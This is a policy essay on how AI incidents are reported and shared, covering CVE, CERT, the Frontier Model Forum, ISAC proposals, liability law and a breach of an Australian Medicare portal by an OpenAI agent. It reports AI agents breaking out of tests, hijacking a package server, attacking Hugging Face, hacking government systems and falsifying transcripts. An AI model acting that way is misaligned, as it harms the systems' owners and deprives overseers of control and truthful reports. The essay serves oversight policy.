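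The objection to a closed channel is that it sends information in only one direction. Slides published by NIST distinguish incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority, from information sharing, which goes back and forth among industry, researchers and government. A report to Michael's office might help the Pentagon, but another developer would not learn from it that agents can turn a package server into a message board unless an official passed that information on.

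Outsiders also find things that officials and companies miss or don't disclose. Independent researchers had no special access when they exposed the posts by OpenAI's agents on the German website and the activity on RubyGems. They could probably have found more if they had known basic facts about other incidents, such as dates and the kinds of systems involved.

If the database were fully public, companies that report voluntarily would report less because every filing could become a news story, and some details would help criminals. Delaying publication would solve much of this. Officials could receive the full report at once and publish a short factual summary after, say, 90 days, unless they gave someone outside the White House, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, a specific reason for withholding it.

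The national security think tank CNAS (2025) recommended a mechanism for reviewing past incidents and learning from them, which is also missing. The Force could ask the president's science advisers to start one, since their report already has to cover model control. To review incidents well, the advisers would need to see the companies' reports, and the Force would have to let them publish criticism of officials who received those reports and did too little.

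## Voluntary sharing: CERT, the CVE list and the Frontier Model Forum

Companies that won't tell a government about an incident may still tell one another, or a neutral expert who promises not to name them. Computer security specialists have relied on such voluntary arrangements since 1988. AI developers have started to copy them, although an AI agent's misbehavior is harder to describe and fix than a software flaw.

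### The Morris worm and the first emergency team

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the internet. He apparently meant it to spread quietly, but it kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too slow to use. A common estimate, partly a guess, is that it infected about 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet.

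Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm and had fixes within about a day. Distributing them was harder because many administrators had disconnected their computers for protection, which also cut off the emails explaining what to do. A friend of Morris's posted an anonymous apology with instructions for stopping the worm, but hardly anyone received it in time.

Within weeks of the Morris worm, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for a computer emergency response team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff ran a round-the-clock hotline, collected reports of break-ins and flaws, looked for people who could fix them, and sent out warnings. They couldn't order anyone to do anything, and they promised not to name victims without permission. Punishing Morris was left to prosecutors, who won a conviction in 1990. Other countries and companies set up their own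 teams, and that same year some of them formed an international association, FIRST, so that each would know whom to call.

In July 2026 Hugging Face had no such contact to ask whether an AI developer had lost track of some agents.

### How coordinated disclosure works

CERT's staff also had to decide how to handle flaws that nobody had exploited yet. Publishing a flaw helps attackers, but keeping it secret leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure.

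The person who finds the flaw reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker confirms that the flaw is real, works out which versions have it, and writes a fix. The two sides agree on a date for the maker to release the fix and publish a description of the flaw, usually crediting the finder. If the maker doesn't respond, or if many companies' products share the flaw, the finder can ask the Carnegie Mellon team to coordinate.

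The Log4j flaw shows how private disclosure can go wrong. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported it privately to Log4j's maintainers on 24 November 2021, and they began working on a fix. On 9 December, before most users had heard of the problem, somebody posted working attack code online. The maintainers released the fix almost immediately, but users had to install it while attackers were scanning for vulnerable machines.

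Coordination also used to give makers too much control. In its early years the Carnegie Mellon team generally kept a flaw's details secret until the maker had a fix, and some makers were slow to produce one. Frustrated researchers began publishing flaws on open mailing lists. In 2000 the team announced that it would normally publish after 45 days, whether or not a fix existed. Google's Project Zero, a group that hunts for flaws, allows 90 days. These deadlines let the finder put some pressure on a large company without help from the law.

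Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, doubts that this procedure suits AI agents. He told Muncaster (2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*) that when a model uses access it should never have had, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish."

Krell is right about the behaviour, but most agent incidents also involve ordinary flaws. OpenAI's agents escaped through holes in a package server, and the server's maker could repair those in the usual way. The usual process doesn't fit the agents' reason for looking for holes, which a developer might need months to change. A 45-day deadline would still be useful if it applied to a factual account of the incident and allowed more time for the repair.

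### One public name for each flaw

Until the late 1990s, each security company used its own names for flaws, so a customer with two scanning tools often couldn't tell whether the tools had found one problem or two. In 1999 researchers at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, started the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. It opened with 321 entries, each with a number, a short description and references. Everyone who works on the Log4j flaw, for example, knows it as CVE-2021-44228.

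Hundreds of organisations besides MITRE, many of them software companies, can assign numbers to flaws in their own products. They follow shared counting rules, under which two flaws generally get separate numbers if a programmer could fix one without fixing the other.

A list of AI incidents would need a similar counting rule, but it couldn't adopt CVE's unchanged, because nobody can fix an agent's behaviour one line at a time. An editor would have to decide whether to record the Hugging Face attack as one incident or 700. Even an arbitrary rule would help regulators, researchers and companies tell when they were discussing the same event.

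### The funding scare of April 2025

The US government pays for the CVE list through a contract between MITRE and CISA. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the list's board in a leaked letter that the contract would expire the next day. The security firm VulnCheck reserved 1,000 CVE numbers in case MITRE stopped issuing them. CISA extended the contract by 11 months, hours before it was due to expire. It later said that the problem had been contract administration and that there had been no shortage of money.

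That explanation is not very comforting. Security teams all over the world use the list, and paperwork in one American agency nearly stopped it.

Several groups tried to reduce this dependence. On 16 April some of the list's board members announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take it over. They had been planning it for a year because they thought relying on a single government sponsor threatened the list's survival and neutrality. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its own vulnerability database in May, and in November it took on a role recruiting and supervising numbering organisations within the CVE programme. In September CISA published plans to keep leading the list. It opposed privatisation but promised to consider other funding and a more varied board.

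The CVE list survived beyond the extended deadline of March 2026, but none of the changes made in 2025 gave it a second major funder, and the services around it have shrunk. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that CISA now sends out fewer alerts and NIST adds context to only some of the flaws on the list. He blamed cuts in federal staff and money.

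An AI incident body with a single government funder would be in a weaker position than the CVE list, because hardly anyone would notice if a small office stopped analysing agents' near misses. If CVE numbers stopped appearing, thousands of companies would notice within a day and complain loudly.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

Leading AI developers fund their own nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in March 2025 the six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which the Forum published on 12 May 2026, describes how the sharing works. By coincidence, one of OpenAI's agents left the first note on the package server that same day.

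Members can share three types of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data; threats to models, such as the methods of a group trying to steal one; and "capabilities of concern", which include offensive hacking, help with biological weapons, and acting autonomously. Members may use what they learn only for listed purposes, such as improving their safeguards, testing their models or preparing for incidents. This restriction helps protect trade secrets.

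The agreement seems broad enough to cover the events at OpenAI, since hundreds of agents cooperating to break out of a test would surely count as a capability of concern. OpenAI could have warned the other members in early July, after its agents took control of the package server, and they could have checked their own tests for similar holes. But Hugging Face, which the agents attacked a week later, is not a member, so a warning sent only to OpenAI's five largest competitors would not have reached it.

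The brief explains who the members are, what they may share and what they may do with it, but outsiders can't learn how many warnings the members have exchanged, which companies contribute and which mostly listen, or whether anyone has ignored a warning. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" in the first year but doesn't describe any. Several developers disclosed containment failures in the summer of 2026. The members may not have warned one another well, or they may all have discovered the problem too late to warn anybody.

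### Sharing, reporting and response

The brief is most useful where it distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. The last column of this table applies the distinction to the events of 2026.

| Activity | When it happens | Who tells whom | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously | Companies, researchers and governments tell one another | Learning and prevention | Warning other developers that agents can turn a package server into a message board |
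| Incident reporting | After an incident, by a deadline | Usually a company tells an authority | Oversight | OpenAI's report to the EU |
| Incident response | As soon as someone detects the incident | Depends on who can help | Containment and repair | Stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July |

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies would share less with competitors if telling them about a problem automatically created a duty to tell a regulator. It also warns that receiving a report doesn't make an institution able to act on it. Both points seem right, and the second applies to any state emergency office that has no one who can read a transcript.

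The Forum also argues that less serious events and warning signs, including many near misses, should be shared through voluntary channels, because regulators might get more reports than they can handle. This would suit its members more than anyone else. GovAI and others want regulators to hear about near misses because they are so informative. Under the Forum's approach, many of those reports would stay among its six members. The Forum could instead publish anonymised accounts, as NASA does with pilots' reports, if it left out enough detail to hide which member was involved.

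The brief also recommends deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. That is reasonable for findings about causes, but the first notice should not wait for that analysis, because it can list the cause as unknown.

The Forum plans to admit more developers and to explore sharing with governments. Three of its members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also hope to launch a safety standards body without government oversight around the end of 2026, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the same companies write the standards and hold the incident reports, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the standards deal with the incidents.

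### Is there an AI ISAC?

Other industries exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). President Clinton encouraged their creation in a 1998 directive, and banks started one the next year. A bank that detects an attack can send the details to the centre, whose analysts warn the other members without naming the bank. Members' fees usually fund these centres.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House's cyber office. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, could describe only an "ongoing policy dialogue" with no completion date.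 By early December there was still no sign that the AI-ISAC had opened.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society. The specialists ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the field's priorities, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies, and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

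Gekker and colleagues argue that AI needs a centre more than most industries do. A handful of companies hold most of the security knowledge, few people understand both machine learning and computer security, and a lesson may be out of date within months. They credit the Frontier Model Forum with some coordination but find gaps in its membership, its depth on security and its daily exchange of operational details. They favour a professional organisation that would also include companies that use AI systems. Members might have to report incidents in return for access to other members' warnings, which would discourage companies from using the warnings without contributing.

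Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and another co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents. The paper discloses these ties, and RAND, which employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check it for bias. The conflict of interest is more worrying for the paper's advice on audits and testing than for its advice on an ISAC, because Irregular wouldn't obviously profit from an ISAC.

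IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's existing centre, wants existing centres to do this work instead of a new organisation (*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*). It has an obvious interest in the question, but it also has members, analysts and working procedures, none of which the AI-ISAC has acquired in over a year. Existing centres could handle stolen credentials and malicious datasets today. They would have more trouble with a developer's discovery that its training method had taught agents to cheat, because few of their members train large models.

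In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow, then let it restore them at the end of the month. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went along. Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion centre that would add secret intelligence to the information shared, partly because companies can't see what the government knows about who is trying to misuse their models. The centre would be most useful against spies and terrorists, and less useful in incidents where nobody outside the company directed the AI agent.

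The White House created a coordination group in July 2026, as Claims Journal reported in *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). AI developers and providers of essential services use it to share information about software flaws that AI has found. The announcement came two days after Hugging Face had cut off OpenAI's agents, but the group's job is to repair flaws that models find, and it has no obvious role when a model exploits one.

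### A draft exchange for agent incidents

The closest thing to an ISAC for misbehaving agents is a draft proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations led by Nvidia, proposed it in August 2026. Hugging Face helped write the draft, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and others, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

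Under the terms set out in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report any case in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses and any agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator has begun to suspect that the activity is unauthorised. Members would have to report these events regardless of whether anyone intended them or whether the agent believed it was in a simulation.

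A member would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. The member would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days "when appropriate" and describe its repairs within 90 days. It would have to keep the evidence, including the agent's prompts, tool calls and permissions.

The Hugging Face attack would clearly have been reportable. If the reporting period had started on 20 July, a confidential report to SAFE would have been due by 24 July and a factual public report by 19 August. OpenAI announced the incident before 19 August but published its detailed report a week after that date.

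The draft's weakness is the phrase "when appropriate", because a company embarrassed by an incident can usually find a reason not to publish. SAFE could remove most of the temptation to withhold reports by letting someone other than the reporting company decide when publication is appropriate.

The draft would let government agencies attend only as observers, and it says no single company should control the findings. Both provisions might encourage companies to join, but SAFE would have no formal safe harbour. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But Nvidia mostly sells chips, so it has less to fear from a lawsuit over an agent than the company that trained the agent.

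### Why antitrust and liability law matter

The Forum's six members compete with one another and train many of the leading models. Antitrust law restricts what they can agree on in private, because competitors that swap information about costs or plans may fix prices. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. AI incidents raise harder cases. If one member found a dangerous fault in a common training method, the safest response might be for all six to stop using the method for a while, but agreeing to do so could look like a cartel holding back its products.

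Liability is a simpler problem. A company's warning to its competitors could be used against it in court, just as a report to a regulator could.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with one another or the federal government. Daniel told Roll Call that the law's definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. Daniel would still like Congress to add newer threats, such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

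The act is more useful to the victim of an agent's attack than to the agent's developer. Hugging Face could share the malicious datasets and the addresses the attack came from, which are typical threat indicators. OpenAI's most valuable lesson would be about how it trained and supervised its agents, which a court might not consider a threat indicator. The act also protects only the sharing of information, so it would not shield OpenAI from liability for the break-in.

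Even this limited protection may not last. The law expired in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long-term renewal because he wants the law to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts.

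On 8 December House members introduced a spending bill that would extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The law's prospects should improve in 2027, when Democrats take over the Senate. Senator Maggie Hassan, whom Matishak expects to lead the committee, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress for protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

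Daniel hadn't seen much change in how existing groups share information, which suggests that trust built over years matters more to them than the statute. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting to share. That would be a problem for an AI-ISAC, because all its members would be just starting to share.

Another federal forum has lost its legal protections. The Department of Homeland Security created ANCHOR-CI to replace an older council where officials and infrastructure companies discussed threats. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* points out that the new charter omits the liability protections that members of the old council had valued most.

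### The public AI Incident Database

In 2018, Sean McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harms and near harms from AI systems. The incidents range from deepfake fraud to a camera that mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what to include. Researchers, journalists and the OECD have built on the database.

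| Question | CVE list | Frontier Model Forum | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | MITRE, for CISA, with a board from industry and government | A nonprofit with six member companies | A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative |
| Who pays? | CISA | The members | Donors |
| What triggers it? | Someone finds a flaw | A member decides to share | Someone submits a report |
| What can it compel? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
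| Who sees the evidence? | The finder, the maker and any coordinator, until publication | The members | Everyone |
| What is published? | A number, a description and references | A general account of the scheme | Entries with their sources |
| Who checks it? | The board, and users who notice mistakes | The members | Editors, and any reader |
| What follows? | Usually a fix | Whatever members decide | Nothing automatic |

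McGregor, the database's founder, had hoped that companies and governments would also collect incidents and connect their records to it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) acknowledges that after eight years this has mostly not happened.

McGregor blames liability for the companies' silence. A list of incidents documents harms, which a plaintiff has to prove, and courts can order a company to hand over its internal records. Company lawyers have grown more nervous because a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial in March 2026, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. Many firms collect some of the same information under legally safer names, as user complaints and bug reports.

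Governments also hesitate to publish reports of harms because doing so may expose a powerful company to lawsuits, whereas publishing a software flaw seems to help everybody. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents, for which they already have practices and institutions such as the CVE list, and move on to other harms later.

That advice made good sense when McGregor gave it in June 2026. A month later, the Hugging Face attack made the distinction it depends on less clear. The attack was a security incident, but the attacker was a product that a wealthy company had built and was testing, and by November California was suing over it. Governments can still collect reports of attacks on AI systems with little opposition, but when the agent is the attacker, they should expect the same resistance from developers that has held back McGregor's database.

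McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This would probably make products safer, and it is better than recording nothing. But it could also hide the original account of what went wrong from outside investigators, who need that account more than they need the requirements.

Some companies disclose their own incidents. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour and promised regular reports, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. These reports will be a better source for the public database than news stories, though OpenAI will choose what goes into them.

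### Candour or protection

There is decent evidence that confidentiality makes people more candid. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA in confidence, and nuclear operators let competitors' staff inspect their plants in private. A rule that made everything public immediately would probably end both practices.

Critics are also right that secrecy protects the members. In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected most of the world's computers. A group of large companies spent about six months preparing fixes in secret. When the news leaked in January 2018, everyone outside the group had only days to prepare, and smaller cloud providers had to rush to respond. Intel admitted to Congress that it hadn't told the government's emergency team. Its reason was that nobody seemed to have exploited the flaws. The secrecy probably did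 protect users, but it also gave the companies in the group a head start of months.

NASA doesn't sell aircraft and the CERT team at Carnegie Mellon has no software business, so when they keep information confidential, they do it for others, and they eventually publish something. The Frontier Model Forum's members keep one another's secrets, and any of them could have the next embarrassing incident. They have good reasons to be candid with each other in private, but very little reason to make what they say public.

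A time limit on secrecy would answer much of the criticism, as it did for software flaws in 2000. The Forum could publish short summaries after a delay, as officials could with reports to the White House, while anyone whose systems an agent had entered would hear immediately, member or not. At the moment, the only evidence that the agreement has made anyone safer is the Forum's own statement. An easier first step would be to publish how many warnings its members exchanged each year and how many led to a change, which would reveal no trade secrets.

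## Incidents that cross borders: the Services Australia breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. No law clearly required the developer in the United States to tell the victim in Australia. AI has no equivalent of the treaty on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents, which was adopted in 1986 after the Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl.

### From the break-in to the prime minister's office

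OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in Australia's parliament. Mitchell objected to the phrase "going rogue" because people who ask a system to hack should expect it to hack, but that objection doesn't apply here.

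The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) gives the date as 18 June, which was the date in the United States at the time. The agent found a way to run its instructions on the portal's server without a password. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

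OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the incident minor in terms of privacy but still serious. The Guardian reported that the agent had also accessed three other systems, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a post on the incident-tracking blog Bot Mutiny. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) suggested this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

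It took 92 days for news of the breach to reach the prime minister's office.

| Period in 2026 | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI's security team had documented it but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia, which runs the portal, had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office did not know |

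OpenAI found the breach by searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It deserves some credit for that, since Services Australia apparently had not noticed the intrusion. The 29-day delay in disclosure that followed is harder to excuse. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long".

The government was mostly to blame for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am, and Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check. They spent the next working days confirming that the flaw was real. Australia's AI Safety Institute and its National Cyber Security Coordinator, the official who manages the response to major cyber incidents, also waited nine days to hear about it.

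### An email to the wrong kind of inbox

Albanese complained that OpenAI had written to a general inbox, which was in fact the address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public. Under the agency's policy, *Report a cyber security system risk*, anyone who spots a weakness should report it as soon as possible but may not test the agency's systems. OpenAI was therefore reporting its own agent's break-in through a channel meant for members of the public who notice flaws. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and evidence, so staff understandably handled it as a routine report of a flaw.

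Australia also has a 24-hour national cyber security hotline. OpenAI could have called it, and a company that wanted urgent attention probably would have. But an agent on the open internet might reach any country, and a developer can't be expected to know the right office to contact in each one.

OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to contact anyone in Australia. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story, says OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament in October that notifying was at their discretion. Both said they would welcome a law. Australia's existing rules mostly put the duty to report on the victim. Organisations must report serious breaches of personal information they hold, and operators of critical infrastructure must report attacks on their own systems. The EU's code of practice sets a five-day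 deadline for developers to report, but they report to the EU's AI Office, which has no duty to notify the Australian government.

Services Australia was in a weak position to complain about late reporting, because it often reported its own breaches late. An audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* examined 165 data breaches that the agency had reported to Australia's privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 of them, the agency took 50 days or more to report the breach after learning of it. OpenAI was fairly quick by comparison. The agency was often unreasonably slow despite its legal duty to report, so Australia will need to enforce whatever duty it creates for AI companies.

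### The rapid review and the apology

OpenAI apologised on 29 September and set up an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, then apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that its first responses "fell short".

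The government ordered a rapid review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). According to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the department worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency. Several of these agencies were helping to assess their own response. Australia had a more independent option in the Cyber Incident Review Board, which the Cyber Security Act 2024 created to conduct no-fault reviews. The board has some power to demand documents, and one of its grounds for a review is that an incident involved novel technology.

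PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* was still fairly frank. It found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but it also criticised the government. Officials had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks but none designed for an incident like this. They were slow to consider what it meant for policy because they weren't sure how novel it was. The government at first published only the 18 recommendations and released the review itself later. The hour-by-hour account of who knew what came from the tabled documents, which Senator Fatima Payman had requested.

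Albanese accepted all the recommendations on 10 November and promised mandatory reporting, a new regulator with "significant penalties", and a bill in 2027. The review was more cautious, recommending that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. Its recommendations create no duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

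Two of the recommendations work against each other. One is that officials explore legal protection for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. This would resemble Australia's "limited use" rule, which restricts what the government may do with information that a hacked company volunteers. The other is that officials consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Australia could adopt both by protecting only the report, as the US Congress did in its 2022 law on cyber incidents, but prosecutors would then need other evidence, most of which would be in California.

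### Evidence in another country

OpenAI offered Services Australia supporting evidence, and PM&C called the company's engagement since the disclosure constructive. But Australia relied on the company's goodwill, as METR did in the Hugging Face inquiry. The transcript, the model and the staff who ran the task were outside Australia's jurisdiction.

The existing legal routes are for criminal cases. Australia can ask the US government for help under a mutual assistance treaty, which often takes months. A newer agreement between the two countries lets Australian investigators send orders directly to American technology companies, but only for serious crimes, and it bars them from targeting Americans or American companies. Investigators could use it to get a suspect's emails from Google, but not to investigate Google itself. Both routes might be unavailable if an AI agent broke in without anyone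 telling it to, because that may not be a crime.

This may be why PM&C recommended encouraging AI companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage". A company with offices and staff in Sydney is easier to regulate, but ministers may hesitate to punish a company the government has courted. A condition on market access seems to avoid this problem. Any developer selling its models in Australia would have to agree to preserve and hand over the records of any incident that affected an Australian system.

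### Ruling out a foreign government

If Services Australia's analysts had spotted the intrusion themselves on 19 June, they would have seen an unknown intruder running commands on a government health server from abroad. A foreign intelligence service would have been a natural suspect. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80%, and that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia and its allies. Blaming one of those countries for an American company's mistake could do serious diplomatic damage.

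Officials would need someone at the developer to ask. A contact point for victims, like the one that could have helped Hugging Face, would also serve a foreign government if it were staffed around the clock.

They would also need a way to check the answer, because a spy agency could use a commercial model, and a friendly government might prefer everyone to believe the break-in was an accident. The Medicare case allows a simple test because the agent left a small file on the server. OpenAI could state the file's name, contents and time of creation, and Services Australia could look for it. A match would show that OpenAI's system had been there. To show that nobody had ordered the break-in, OpenAI would also have to show the agent's instructions and transcript, preferably to technical experts from both governments. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, since METR found agents falsifying transcripts,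 but it would be much better evidence than the company's word.

### What Chernobyl exposed

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 kilometres away, and its managers first suspected a leak at their own plant. Swedish scientists found a mixture of radioactive substances that pointed to a damaged reactor rather than a bomb, and the wind direction suggested it had come from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident, but that evening Moscow released a statement of a few sentences.

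By then, other governments had lost more than two days in which they could have warned farmers, tested milk or told people to stay indoors. Sweden had also spent part of a day investigating the wrong plant. That September, despite the Cold War, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The convention covers civilian and military reactors, but lets each state decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. If an accident may send radioactive material across a border in quantities that matter for safety, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, the countries at risk. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then follow up with the known or assumed cause, the likely course of the release, weather data and any protective measures. It must also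 respond promptly when an affected state asks for more information. These duties extend to accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction.

Each party names a contact point that is always available. The IAEA's emergency centre in Vienna receives a notice on a standard form, checks with the sender that it is genuine, and passes it to the other contact points and to bodies such as the World Health Organization. The centre can ask for more details and offer expert help. It also runs regular exercises, some with no warning, to test whether the contacts answer.

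| Question | Australia's rapid review | Early Notification Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | The prime minister's department, with other agencies | States send notices; the IAEA relays them |
| Who pays? | The Australian government | IAEA member states |
| What triggers it? | A decision by the government | A release that may cross a border and affect safety |
| What can it compel? | Apparently nothing from OpenAI | A notice and answers, with no penalty for refusing |
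| Who sees the evidence? | Officials | The IAEA and other governments |
| What is published? | Recommendations first, the review later | IAEA updates, based largely on what states report |
| Who checks it? | Parliament | Other countries' radiation monitors |
| What follows? | A promised bill | Protective measures, and help if a state asks for it |

### How the convention has performed

The convention has made prompt notification normal but not certain. In June 2008 Slovenia warned its neighbours within hours of a coolant leak at its Krško plant, although no radiation escaped. Its first message mistakenly labelled the event an exercise. Such errors can happen even in a well-drilled system, but the states knew whom to contact and could correct this one the same day.

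In March 2011 the IAEA was in touch with Japan within hours of the earthquake that led to the Fukushima disaster. Within days its director general, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for faster and more detailed information, and he flew to Tokyo to get it. Japanese officials didn't understand what was happening inside the reactors. The agency could relay only the information it had, and its members later asked it to add its own analysis of how an emergency might develop. A similar agency for AI would have the same difficulty, because a developer often won't know at first why its agents misbehaved.

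The worst failure came in autumn 2017, when monitors across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that doesn't occur naturally. The IAEA asked governments for information, and none accepted responsibility. Scientists later traced the most likely source to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied the plant was the source. The amounts over Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that the release fell below the convention's threshold, much as Californian officials argued about the Hugging Face break-in. The convention has no penalties, and many states opted out of its binding dispute-settlement procedures.

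But everyone knew something had happened. A government considering silence about a large release has to expect that its neighbours' instruments will detect it, and this probably does more for compliance than the text of the treaty. AI incidents rarely leave a trace that other countries can detect. The Medicare portal's operators apparently saw nothing for 83 days, and Australia would probably never have known if OpenAI had kept quiet. An AI convention would therefore have to put more weight on duties to search for incidents and keep logs.

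A treaty like the nuclear one would also need supporting domestic law. It would have required the US government to warn Australia, but the government could only have passed on what OpenAI had told it, and no federal law clearly required OpenAI to tell it anything.

### What exists for AI

The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime comes closest to providing a binding emergency contact list. Its parties, which include Australia and the United States but not China, must each have a contact available day and night to help with criminal investigations. A victim's government can ask another country's contact to have computer records preserved, which would have been useful if Services Australia had discovered the intrusion first. But the convention doesn't oblige a country to warn others, and its contact system is designed for cases where somebody is investigating a crime.

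National AI institutes have more of the necessary expertise. Ten of them, or equivalent government bodies, formed an international network in November 2024. Its members include Australia, Britain, Japan, the United States and the European Commission, and they have tested agents together and compared methods. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Australia's institute has begun safety tests of frontier systems and finished a project on the risks of many agents interacting. Staff at these institutes could read a transcript and judge whether a company's explanation was plausible. However, the network has no power to demand transcripts, and Australia's institute got no early warning in September despite being a member.

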